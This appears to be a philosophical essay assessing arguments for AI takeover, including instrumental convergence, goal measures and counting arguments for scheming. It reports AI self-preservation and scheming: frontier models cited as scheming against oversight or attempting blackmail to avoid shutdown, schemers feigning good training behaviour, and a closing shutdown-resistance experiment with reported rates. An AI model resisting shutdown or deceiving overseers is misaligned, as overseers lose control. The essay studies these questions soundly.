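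A deadline on the AI's goal protects people only if the AI can't do much before then, and a limit on how much it wants protects them only while a takeover would be risky or take a lot of resources. But with either limit, the case for takeover depends much more on circumstances than it does for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that many AI systems may have short-term goals. For example, a player who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time acquiring resources to invest in better chess. People make plans for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years, so there may be limited demand for an AI with very distant goals. Training on fairly short-term goals might still produce long-term ones, but she thinks it's unclear whether it would.

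### Systems that pursue goals without maximising

The formula also assumes that the AI maximises something. Grace accepts that maximisers with many different goals would want to control everything. For example, if one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be cubes, a world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they may still fight over the energy needed to make it.

She objects that a system can push towards an outcome without taking every good opportunity to bring it about, and she calls such systems pseudo-agents. Every physical system is one to some degree, because exact maximisation would take too much computation. They range from an ordinary thermostat to a machine that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire, with humans somewhere in between.

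Grace thinks machines could be useful well below the human level. A robot might tidy a house by following an enormous number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north". Its designers would have chosen rules that usually leave the house tidy, but no rule would lead the robot to look for strange new ways to get the house tidy, or to redesign itself to tidy better.

Customers have a reason to want something more goal-directed than such a machine, because goal-directed systems work out the strategy as well as carrying it out. But if maximisers tend to do harmful things whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers also have a reason to stop short of a maximiser. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

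Omohundro expected systems to turn themselves into maximisers by removing their own inconsistencies. Grace gives a case where the repair fails. An agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and pears, and decides to value them equally. Bananas, oranges and pears are now all equal, but the agent still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failures are rarer than successful repairs. She argues that the pressure towards maximising has some finite strength, that disaster requires some particular amount of it, and that nobody has measured either.

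One of her illustrations is now dated. In 2022 she could picture an economy where most demand was for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. Developers have since put much effort into systems that plan and act over many steps. But the distinction between maximisers and weaker pseudo-agents still holds, because an AI can complete a long project without treating the rest of the world as material for it.

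### How far an agent would go

Thorstad is mainly concerned with the weight an AI gives to harm ($k$). He criticizes an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that some misaligned AI systems will seek power over people and that the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control. Thorstad thinks this argument depends on the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue certain instrumental goals so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

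An agent can want money without being willing to rob a bank for it, as one critic says of himself. Very few people seek control of the whole world, and he thinks this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most would find world domination unappealing.

Calling an AI misaligned doesn't show that it is dangerous. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad offers two stronger readings of misalignment that might show danger. In the first, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, an AI gives far too little weight to people losing power. In the second, rapid swamping, it gives that loss a respectable weight but values something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. In the formula, the first reading makes $k$ too small, and the second makes the sum in front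 of it too large.

Russell imagines an AI whose only instruction is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad replies that this example fits a machine whose designers must write its goal as a bare formula, but that language models understand a good deal about what people mean. When he gave the instruction to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it proposed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused, saying its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

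GPT-4o is an old model, and Thorstad calls it far from the best. A newer one would probably answer at least as well, but the test measures only a model's answers about an imaginary case. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, a set of replies to critics, cite later findings that frontier models schemed against oversight or attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. Ngo and his co-authors also explain why understanding might not be enough. The training algorithm selects a model's goals for scoring well, and has other tendencies such as a preference for simple goals, rather than leaving the model to pick its goals after working out what its developers meant.

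Thorstad's broader conclusion doesn't depend on GPT-4o. He agrees with Gallow that the argument can't work with only a few assumptions about what AI systems are like, which is how many writers have presented it. He thinks a defender must say something about how the AI is built, how it learns and what its training contains.

### A goal that survives reflection

GPT-4o treated the instruction as something to weigh against other aims. In a paper in the journal *Ratio*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the standard case for AI risk both relies on and excludes the kind of intelligence that can do this. They reconstruct the case from two premises, the first being that superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control, and the second being the orthogonality thesis. Together, these are meant to show that such an AI could have a goal incompatible with human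 existence and that nobody could stop it.

Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises of the takeover argument. An AI that escapes human control would need general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. If so, the argument is invalid. Müller and Cannon don't claim to have shown that AI is safe.

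Their example is a machine whose goal is to win at Go. Instrumental intelligence lets it work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. On their reading of the orthogonality thesis, it can't consider whether an honest win would be more honourable, or whether some things matter more than Go.

But the charge of a double meaning probably fails. The thesis doesn't restrict what an agent can think about. The machine might consider and even believe these ideas but still care only about winning, much as Parfit's character can plan skilfully around his indifference to future Tuesdays. Escaping human control may also take only instrumental intelligence. A machine that could plan better than anyone about computers, money and people's reactions would be dangerous even if it never thought about honour.

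The formula writes $U$ as a single fixed function, which hides the assumption that the AI will keep its goal while revising everything else it believes. Bostrom expects this because an agent judges any change of goal by the goal it has now, but that reasoning presupposes a settled goal. An AI with a loose set of conflicting aims might sort them out by reflection and end up with different ones. Müller and Cannon assume that the results of such reflection wouldn't be random. That may be right, but a process that isn't random can still lead reliably to bad aims.

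### What training on long tasks might select

Defenders can accept that the argument depends on the AI having a goal with a particular form, and reply that training will tend to produce such a goal. Ngo and colleagues give several reasons to expect broadly scoped goals, which they define as goals that apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. It seems to have learned something more general than its training required. Other models have solved longer versions of the problems they trained on. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler for a network to represent, so training might favour "follow instructions" over "follow instructions until a certain moment". People also extend their goals. Someone who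 grew up wanting the approval of a few neighbours may come to seek it from millions of strangers or from later generations. Developers may also train AI directly on long-term work, such as scientific research or running a large organisation.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers the last possibility more closely. Training often divides an AI's activity into episodes and rewards what it achieves within each one, so an AI could learn to care only about results within the episode. Carlsmith's intuition is that long episodes raise the chance of a goal that reaches beyond the episode "at least somewhat". An AI that has practised on long projects will already have many habits of attending to the future and planning for it, so less further training is needed to make it care about what happens after the episode ends.

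This claim is modest, which suits the evidence. The French example is about a change of language, and solving a longer problem isn't the same as caring about the next century. A bigger problem for the takeover argument is that InstructGPT generalised obedience. If training tends to broaden whatever an AI learns, it may broaden an aversion to hurting people as much as a desire for results. Broad scope makes good goals more reliable as well as making bad ones more dangerous.

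### One open-ended want among a hundred

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that they don't expect a superintelligence to have a single goal. They picture it caring about anywhere from a hundred to ten million strange things. Even if nearly all of these were easy to satisfy, it could still do more for any open-ended ones with the whole universe than with a share of it.

Suppose an AI has 100 wants, and each has an independent 1% chance of being open-ended. The chance that at least one is open-ended is

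$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

With 1,000 wants, it is more than 99.99%. The limited wants don't cancel this out. Once the AI has its quart of milk and cup of coffee, those wants give it no further reason to act, so it uses whatever resources are left to pursue the open-ended want.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the wants are independent. They all come from one training process, which may produce open-ended wants regularly or not at all. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and that in the first, each want has an independent 2% chance of being open-ended. The average chance for a single want is still 1%, but the chance of at least one among 100 wants falls to $0.5 \times (1 - 0.98^{100})$, or about 43%. Adding more wants can't raise it above 50%.

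The other wants can also restrain the AI before it acts. Suppose it can satisfy 99 of them peacefully, each worth 1, and a takeover would raise the last one from 0 to 1. If a failed attempt would lose everything, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 99%. The AI will readily pursue the open-ended want only if doing so doesn't set back the others, or if that want's value keeps growing until the others hardly count.

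### Adding an aversion to harm

If a long list of wants is likely to contain an open-ended one, it may also contain an aversion to harming people. Give each of the 100 wants a 1% chance of being open-ended, a separate 1% chance of being an aversion strong enough to rule out harm, and a 98% chance of being neither. The chance that the AI has an open-ended want and no such aversion is

$$0.99^{100} - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.366 - 0.133 \approx 0.23$$

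The first term is the chance that the list contains no aversion, and the second is the chance that it contains neither an aversion nor an open-ended want. So the 63% falls to 23%. With 1,000 wants the figure is about 0.004%, because a list that long almost certainly contains both. On these assumptions, though, adding wants at first increases the danger, from 1% with a single want to about 25% with 70, and then reduces it.

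Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption of equal chances. A want for almost anything could be open-ended, while an aversion to harming people has to be about people. If each want had only a 0.1% chance of being such an aversion, the result would be about 57%, close to the original figure. But developers train their systems not to hurt anyone, which could make this aversion far more likely than any randomly chosen want. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about humans, but they don't think current methods can be relied on to produce one that does.

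The strength of the aversion matters as much as its presence. The paperclip maximiser could make $10^{55}$ paperclips by taking over and $10^{20}$ by trading peacefully. If it counts every death as a loss of $10^{20}$ paperclips, killing eight billion people counts as a loss of about $10^{30}$, which is so small beside $10^{55}$ that the seemingly enormous aversion makes no difference. This is Thorstad's rapid swamping. If the AI instead values paperclips by the base-10 logarithm of their number, it still always prefers more of them, but the takeover raises the value only from 20 to 55. An aversion worth more than 35 on that scale would prevent the killing. Swamping therefore requires an open-ended want whose value also grows fast enough.

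An aversion that no number of paperclips could outweigh might still have loopholes of the kind Ngo and his co-authors warn about. They describe an AI that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably turn up some that it counts as honest and we don't. In the same way, an AI that refused to harm anyone might find a harmful plan that its own concept of harm didn't cover.

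Yudkowsky has argued that leaving out one human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace is more hopeful that an AI's values could closely match ours. She compares such an omission to leaving the nose off a face, which a child drawing from memory might do but systems that learn from photographs almost never do. An AI that learned our values as well as those systems learned faces might carry them out very well.

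Her comparison is persuasive for an AI that does typical things, but weaker for a maximiser, which searches for whatever scores highest and may find it where the learned value is wrong. So if she is right to doubt that AI systems will be maximisers, their values may not have to be as accurate.

Even a perfect aversion to harm wouldn't rule out every takeover, since an AI might gain lasting control without injuring anyone. To prevent that, the AI would also have to be averse to controlling people against their will.

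### Goals that employers will want

In the article that drew the replies, which has the same main title, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One is that the AI's goals give it no reason to destroy us. They object that AI systems don't form goals at random and that we already know quite a lot about what the goals will be. Developers, they argue, want to sell AI workers to companies. A good worker promotes its employer's success over the long term, and companies are often in conflict, so developers will be building systems that help some people against others.

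This supplies much of what the critics say is missing. An AI that works for a company has to care about the world outside its computer, and it may plan years ahead. Cappelen and his co-authors add that a harmlessly indifferent AI wouldn't last as a product. If one left Earth to explore space, the laboratories would go back to building one they could use.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict doesn't entail destruction. Nation states have long-term goals, favour some people over others and often fight, but this alone is no reason to expect a powerful state to destroy humanity. He asks for a mechanism by which conflict would lead to destruction. He also thinks that if developers have an incentive to avoid indifferent systems, they have a much stronger one to avoid systems that would wipe people out.

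Svarc also doesn't accept instrumental convergence as the missing mechanism. As a father, he needs some resources and power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always best for him. A defender would need what Svarc calls Instrumental Power Risk, the claim that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the AI's best option overall even if this destroys humanity. This claim is close to Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Svarc adds that more capable agents may have more complicated goals, which could include deferring to humans, avoiding violence or respecting certain procedures.

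Cappelen and colleagues respond that they are sympathetic to both points, but they question the comparison with nation states because peace between states relies partly on deterrence, and humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They are also considering a span of thousands of years, and states might well cause a catastrophe in that time too.

To strengthen the argument from convergence, these critics propose assuming more about the AI's surroundings. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. An AI in that position would have much less to lose by seizing power. The estimated risk of catastrophe is then the product of three probabilities: that the AI seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe occurs if both happen. With invented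 values of 50%, 40% and 20%, the result is 4%.

A figure like that would be enough for Cappelen and his co-authors. They offer convergence as one of several considerations, and need it only to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. A story that leaves the AI's goal blank depends on a much stronger claim, that convergence makes takeover likely for nearly every goal the AI might have. Their argument also makes the outcome depend partly on how people choose to treat the systems they build, which affects the second of the three probabilities.

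## Which measure over goals makes "almost any" true

Cappelen and his co-authors need only a modest probability that an AI will seek power, while a story that leaves the AI's goal blank needs a very high one. Both probabilities depend on how the possible goals are weighted. A measure over goals gives every set of goals a weight from 0 to 1, and the set of all possible goals has a weight of 1. If two sets have no goal in common, their combined weight is the sum of their weights. "Almost any goal" then means a set with a weight close to 1, and whether a set qualifies can depend on the measure.

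### Infinitely many goals on each side

It would be simpler to count goals, but there are infinitely many of them. Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many goals favour each act over the other. Suppose an AI can seize a power station or leave it alone. If it seizes the station, there's a 70% chance that computers will one day outnumber people. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. Give every history in which computers outnumber people the value $x$, and every other history a lower value $y$. Seizing the station is then better by

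$$(0.7 - 0.2)(x - y)$$

which is positive for every such pair of numbers. If $x$ and $y$ change places, leaving the station alone is better by the same amount. (All the goals on one side so far express a single preference on different scales, but slight changes to the values of individual histories give infinitely many that really differ.)

The fact that two sets are both infinite doesn't make either one a majority. Whether most whole numbers are odd, for example, depends on the order in which they are listed. In the usual order, half are odd. But if they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, about two thirds of any long stretch is odd, even though every whole number still appears exactly once.

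A claim about every goal, or about no goal, doesn't need a measure over goals. For example, Gallow describes an agent that can either bring about any outcome for certain or choose an act that leaves the outcome to chance. If the agent cares only about outcomes, the gamble is never better than the best certain act, whatever the agent's goal, because it can bring about its favourite outcome for certain. But defenders of the takeover argument admit exceptions, so they need a measure to show that the exceptions have little weight.

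### Symmetry under permutation

If nobody knows what an agent wants, there seems to be no reason to expect it to prefer paperclips to staples. A measure over goals that reflects this ignorance should stay the same when the utilities of two outcomes are swapped. Turner's theorems count permutations for this reason, and Tarsney makes the same symmetry one of his conditions for a random goal.

Many measures are symmetric in this sense, and they can lead to different conclusions about what an agent will probably do. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two kinds of influence. For example, with four possible outcomes, one path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The other path lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

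An agent that dislikes one outcome and values the others at 1 should rule out the one it dislikes. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise its chance. Their expected utilities are:

| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dislikes only one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A measure that gives nearly all its weight to agents in the top row is symmetric if each outcome is equally likely to be the one they dislike. One that favors the bottom row as heavily can also be symmetric. A random agent almost certainly rules out an outcome under the first measure, and almost certainly raises the chance of one under the second. Tarsney calls the top-row agents, which mostly want protection from a few bad outcomes, easy to please, and the bottom-row agents, which want a better chance of the few good ones, hard to please.

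Comparing how much power each path gives the agent doesn't help. One natural way to score power, which Tarsney mentions, is to find the highest probability the agent could give each set of outcomes and average the results. In this example both paths get the same score, about 0.65. A method that broke the tie would still be wrong about one of the two kinds of agent. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict a random agent's choices without further information about where its goals come from.

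### Independent draws

Gallow's measure adds some of that information by treating how much an AI likes one world as independent of how much it likes any other. He bases this on the orthogonality thesis, arguing that if an AI's intelligence implies nothing about its desires, our probabilities shouldn't favour some desires over others. With finitely many worlds, drawing the AI's liking for each world independently from the same bell curve satisfies his conditions.

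Tarsney declines to assume independence, because he doesn't think ignorance about an agent's goals clearly justifies it. Independence doesn't settle the four-outcome choice either. Call the utilities $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, from highest to lowest. Ruling out the worst outcome is better than raising the best one exactly when

$$b + c > a + d$$

If all four utilities come from the same bell curve, the agent is equally likely to take either path, because reflecting the utilities about the average reverses the inequality. If they come from an exponential distribution, where most outcomes are worth little and a few are worth far more, the agent makes its favourite outcome more likely with probability 3/4. If they come from the mirror image of that distribution, where most outcomes are good and a few are terrible, it rules out the worst outcome with probability 3/4. All three measures treat the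 outcomes alike and draw their utilities independently.

Some readers wanted to drop independence altogether. A commenter on Gallow's draft suggested a Gaussian process, which generates random functions and can give similar worlds similar values. This is more realistic, but it requires specifying which worlds are similar, and in the village and bicycle example the prediction depended on that choice.

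### Weight by length of description

Arbital instead defines convergence over goals that someone could write down as computer programs. It takes every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in a simple language, such as a stripped-down version of Python, and treats each one as a utility function. It discards programs that take too long to run, and those that score outcomes so irregularly that nobody could search for a good plan with a realistic amount of computing power. A strategy is convergent if the best plan anyone could find uses it for at least 90% of the remaining programs. Arbital calls this threshold arbitrary and judges whether the share is that high "in an intuitive sense" rather than calculating it.

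Arbital's filter provides a principled reason to reject goals like those in Gallow's model. A short program could give each possible history a meaningless score by scrambling its description, so that a trillion paperclips scored high and a trillion and one scored low. No planner could do much with such a goal, so the filter would exclude it. Most of the remaining goals have some pattern that a planner can exploit.

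Counting every program under the length limit equally can strongly favor simple goals, depending on how programs end. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so with a limit of 1,000 bits, programs of 990 bits or fewer make up only about one in a thousand before the filter. But some languages let a program end early and ignore the bits that follow. In those languages, a goal that needs 50 bits appears among the 1,000-bit programs $2^{950}$ times, once for every way of filling the unused bits, while a goal that needs 60 bits appears $2^{940}$ times. The simpler goal therefore has 1,024 times the weight.

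What counts as simple depends on the language too. In a language with a built-in command for human welfare, a program that promotes human welfare can be very short. A translator between two languages might take only 100 bits, but adding 100 bits to a program can divide its weight by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Description length is a reasonable guide to how likely a goal is when the language suits the way real systems acquire their goals, and checking that requires looking at how they acquire them.

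### The distribution that training produces

Developers produce an AI's goals through training rather than picking them from a list of programs. Another comment on Gallow's draft describes the idea of "most goals" as highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst. The commenter says the only non-arbitrary measure is the one that results from the training procedure developers actually use, and that it's far from obvious that this measure favours dangerous goals. This directly answers Gallow, who had asked his critics to name a better distribution than his own.

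Suppose a laboratory trains the same system 1,000 times from different random starting points. If 30 of the resulting systems have a certain goal, that goal's weight is about 3%. This is the right measure for the takeover argument, because $w(g)$ in the weighted sum is the probability that the AI ends up with goal $g$. The other three measures are useful only so far as they approximate this one.

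This measure still involves choices. Laboratories train on different data and change their methods when they dislike the results, so someone has to decide which procedure to repeat 1,000 times. Someone also has to work out what goal each system has. CoinRun's agents seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved it. And developers may not yet have invented the procedure that will produce an AI capable of takeover. The commenter is right about which measure matters, but nobody knows what it is for the most important systems. Experiments on existing models give some evidence, without which people tend to treat the possibilities as equally likely.

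### Cubes and patience

Under the principle of indifference, you give every possibility the same probability when you have no reason to favour any of them. This works well for a die, but it gives contradictory answers when the possibilities can be divided up in more than one way. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave an example about lines drawn across a circle, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen has a simpler one about a factory that makes cubes.

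If all you know is that the cubes have sides of up to 2 centimetres, the probability that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less depends on what you measure. Treating all lengths alike gives 1/2. Equivalently, each face has an area of up to 4 square centimetres, and you want the probability that it is 1 or less. Treating all areas alike gives 1/4. The volume is up to 8 cubic centimetres, and treating all volumes alike gives 1/8. The answers differ even though the question and your information are the same each time.

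An AI's patience leads to the same problem. In Turner's model, an agent with a discount rate of $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 10 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.9. If you know only that $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 0.999 and treat every value as equally likely, the chance that the agent looks more than 10 steps ahead is about 10%. But the same range runs from 1 to 1,000 steps, and if you treat every number of steps as equally likely, the chance is about 99%. Patience often determines whether an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown, so the choice of variable can decide whether a small minority of goals or an overwhelming majority give it that reason.

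Symmetry under permutation is the principle of indifference applied to outcomes. That's why dividing shutdown among 16 shelves could reverse a prediction.

### A counting argument about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), is the best-known attack on this kind of reasoning. It criticizes an argument in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, where a schemer is an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. According to this argument, almost any goal that extends beyond a training episode could motivate scheming, whereas an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

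Belrose and Pope reply with a parody in which developers train a neural network to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that assign a sum to every pair has about 430 million digits. The network in the experiment they cite trained on 992 problems. Requiring the right answer to all 992 removes only about 4,000 of those digits, and nearly all the remaining functions give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. Networks learn to add anyway, although by the logic of the counting argument training should produce one that has memorised its 992 answers and can't add.

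Networks can fail in this way. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for getting unseen examples wrong. These networks were almost perfect on their training data and did no better than chance on new data. Many had internal settings quite close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right, yet ordinary gradient descent doesn't arrive at such bad networks.

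Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such arguments to those of creationists, who count the possible sequences of a protein's building blocks and conclude that a working protein is very unlikely to have arisen by chance. Natural selection doesn't pick sequences at random from all the possible ones, nor does gradient descent pick networks that way.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid and that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is very low, "perhaps 0.1% or less". The parody supports only a much weaker claim, that treating all functions alike is a terrible guide to what training produces. Rejecting this bad reason to expect schemers isn't evidence that they're rare, because a different measure could still give them a great deal of weight.

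### Is a goal the right thing to count?

Belrose and Pope anticipate one way to defend the argument. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying indifference only to the variable that explains the others. If the factory's workers set the length of the cubes' sides with a dial, length explains area and volume, so you should treat all lengths as equally likely. Someone might similarly say that an AI's goal explains its behaviour. Indifference would then apply to goals but not to functions, and the parody would fail.

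They answer that a network's habits come before its goal. In their view, training gives the network a collection of habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is a label people use to summarise them. A frog snaps at both flies and small black dots, and they see no reason to think there must be an exact fact about which it is really aiming at. They also argue that a network with a separate slot for its goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep knowledge useful for countless goals it doesn't have.

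Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. Someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know that the ticket will help. If AI systems become as strategic as people, their goals will presumably explain their actions in the same way. This seems right, and the frog's two descriptions do differ when a black dot isn't a fly. But it doesn't justify indifference about goals. Training still has to produce whatever goal an AI represents, so the goal isn't the most basic variable even if it explains everything the AI does afterwards.

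### Replies to the parody

Carlsmith also said he prefers a hazier version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so he gives scheming substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training will avoid them. If Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it would be strange to feel confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Suppose you then learn that he went golfing last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have misled you about the golf, but you would still have little reason to rule out the Chinese restaurants.

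Carlsmith argued that critics who want to use the failed prediction about memorising as evidence against scheming have to identify something that gradient descent favours in networks that generalise and that schemers lack. Consistency doesn't qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards. Simplicity might explain why networks generalise, but a schemer could have a very simple goal. He accepted that good evidence about what training favours would matter far more than any count.

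Bob's case makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because we know about only one golfing trip, while networks have generalised on many tasks. Anyone who had counted functions and predicted that networks wouldn't generalise would have been wrong nearly every time. But all those predictions were about whether good performance carries over to new examples, and a schemer's good performance would carry over too, until it had a chance to gain power.

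Several commenters on the essay defended a corrected count, which counts networks instead of functions. They drew on a point that one of them credited to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger: a simple rule leaves much of a network free to vary, so many more networks implement a simple rule than a complicated one. By this count, you should expect a network to learn addition. But "the goal is helpfulness" is still one entry in a long list that also includes "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus". On this view, a measure that predicts generalisation can still give most of its weight to goals nobody intended.

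A sceptic in the same discussion asked what counting possibilities adds once they have different weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet you can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6. The sceptic also pointed out that CoinRun's fault was easy to correct. When researchers placed the coin randomly in a couple of percent of training episodes, agents learned to go to the coin, even though a huge number of stranger rules would have fitted the same episodes.

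The best answer to this is that CoinRun's agents couldn't scheme. An AI that understood its training well enough could give the right answers whatever its goal was, so further examples wouldn't narrow that goal down. Neither count shows how far training has already settled an AI's goals by the time it can scheme. If ordinary examples have mostly settled them by then, CoinRun is an encouraging precedent, but if they are still largely open, the long list of unintended goals is a real concern.

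### Does it hold under every reasonable measure?

One defender in that discussion retreated to the broader claim that, under every measure that seems reasonable, an AI would care about things other than human values. If so, the choice of measure would not matter, but the claim concerns only misalignment, and Thorstad's green-tea AI was misaligned without being dangerous. The takeover argument also needs the claim that most of these misaligned goals would lead an AI to try to take power.

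That claim is much more sensitive to the measure. Suppose each possible outcome is either good for an AI, with a utility of 1, or bad, with a utility of 0. Draw these values independently, with a probability $r$ that any given outcome is good. The AI can pick one of ten outcomes peacefully, or attempt a takeover that will probably bring it a good outcome but might fail and leave it with a bad one. It will attempt the takeover only if all ten peaceful outcomes are bad, which has a probability of

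$$(1 - r)^{10}$$

If one outcome in a hundred is good, the probability of a takeover attempt is about 90%. If half are good, it is about 0.1%, because the AI almost always has a satisfactory outcome already. Both measures are symmetric and use independent draws, and neither assumes that the AI has any special liking for humans.

A defender could call the second measure unreasonable because an AI with strange goals is unlikely to find half of all outcomes good. That may be true, but it is a claim about what AI systems will want, and not knowing their goals doesn't support it. The measure that training produces must also count as reasonable. Nobody yet knows what that measure will be for a very powerful AI, so nobody can say that the conclusion holds under every reasonable measure.

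The rule for absolute power does hold across measures. Under this rule, an AI with no objection to the act itself attempts a takeover whenever its chance of success exceeds the utility it can expect without one. But using the rule to predict an attempt requires knowing that expected utility.

### When a modest weight is enough

Defenders can also give up "almost any" and say that dangerous goals need only a modest weight. Let $D$ be a set of dangerous goals, and suppose an AI with any of them would take over with a probability of at least $p$. Then

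$$P(\text{takeover}) \ge w(D) \times p$$

If $D$ has a weight of 10% and $p$ is 50%, the risk is at least 5%, whatever an AI would do with the other goals. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Tarsney makes a similar point in remarking that a 50% chance of power-seeking would be worrying enough, as does Carlsmith in the hazy version of the counting argument.

This position is much easier to defend, but it still needs a lower limit for $w(D)$, which can't come from the number of goals in $D$. $D$ could contain infinitely many goals and have a weight of only 0.1%. With the same $p$, the guaranteed risk would then be 0.05%, a hundred times smaller. In the general form of the argument given in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys will probably yield an X "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Developers are trying hard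 to produce a Y, so the argument depends on how strong a reason their efforts give us to expect one.

Uncertainty about the measure itself helps the defender here. Suppose one account of training gives dangerous goals a weight of 50%, and another gives them 0.1%. Someone who thinks the optimistic account is four times as likely to be right should use the average:

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 0.10$$

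A person would have to be more than 98% confident in the optimistic account to bring this probability below 1%, so they can find Belrose and Pope mostly convincing and still have good reason to worry.

But the 20% needs support too. It might have been sensible to give some credence to a measure that treats all functions alike before anyone had trained large networks, but so many networks have since learned to generalise that this credence should now be close to zero. Evidence about training could also bring our credence in the pessimistic account of goals, or in the optimistic one, close to zero. A defender who settles for a weight of 10% can no longer say that the AI's goal makes little difference, because with 90% of the weight on other goals, whether a takeover happens may depend mainly on that goal.

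## Experiments that change or remove the AI's goal

Nobody can yet read an AI system's final goals from its network, but researchers can give a system a task, change or remove the task, and observe how the system responds to obstacles. If the goal hardly matters, an AI should keep resisting shutdown and acquiring resources when its task changes.

### What each explanation predicts

Instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will still resist shutdown if researchers change its goal, but not if they remove the goal or if shutdown would no longer interfere with it. For example, a robot that has to deliver coffee by nine has no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. If an AI resisted shutdown that didn't interfere with any goal, that might be just as worrying, but it would need another explanation.

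There are several candidates. An AI may want to survive for its own sake, like the Agent-4 collective. It may be trying to obey a prompt whose instructions conflict. It may be playing a part, since language models learn from a great deal of fiction in which machines refuse to shut down. Or training that rewarded finished tasks may have left it with a habit of finishing them. Roughly, the explanations predict the following:

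| Explanation of resistance | The task changes | Shutdown comes after the task | A clear order puts shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | Continues | Stops | Depends how much the AI cares about obeying |
| Survival as a final goal | Continues | Continues | Depends how much the AI cares about obeying |
| Obedience to a confusing prompt | Depends on the wording | Stops | Stops |
| Role-play | Depends on the story | Depends on the story | Depends on the story |
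| Habit of finishing tasks | Continues | Stops | May continue |

Shutting an AI down after it finishes its task can reveal a strong desire to survive, because an AI with that desire would still resist. If the AI stops resisting, the test doesn't show whether its earlier resistance came from an instrumental goal, obedience or habit, since all three predict that resistance will stop once the task is done.

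### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known test. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a script to switch the model off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

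The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

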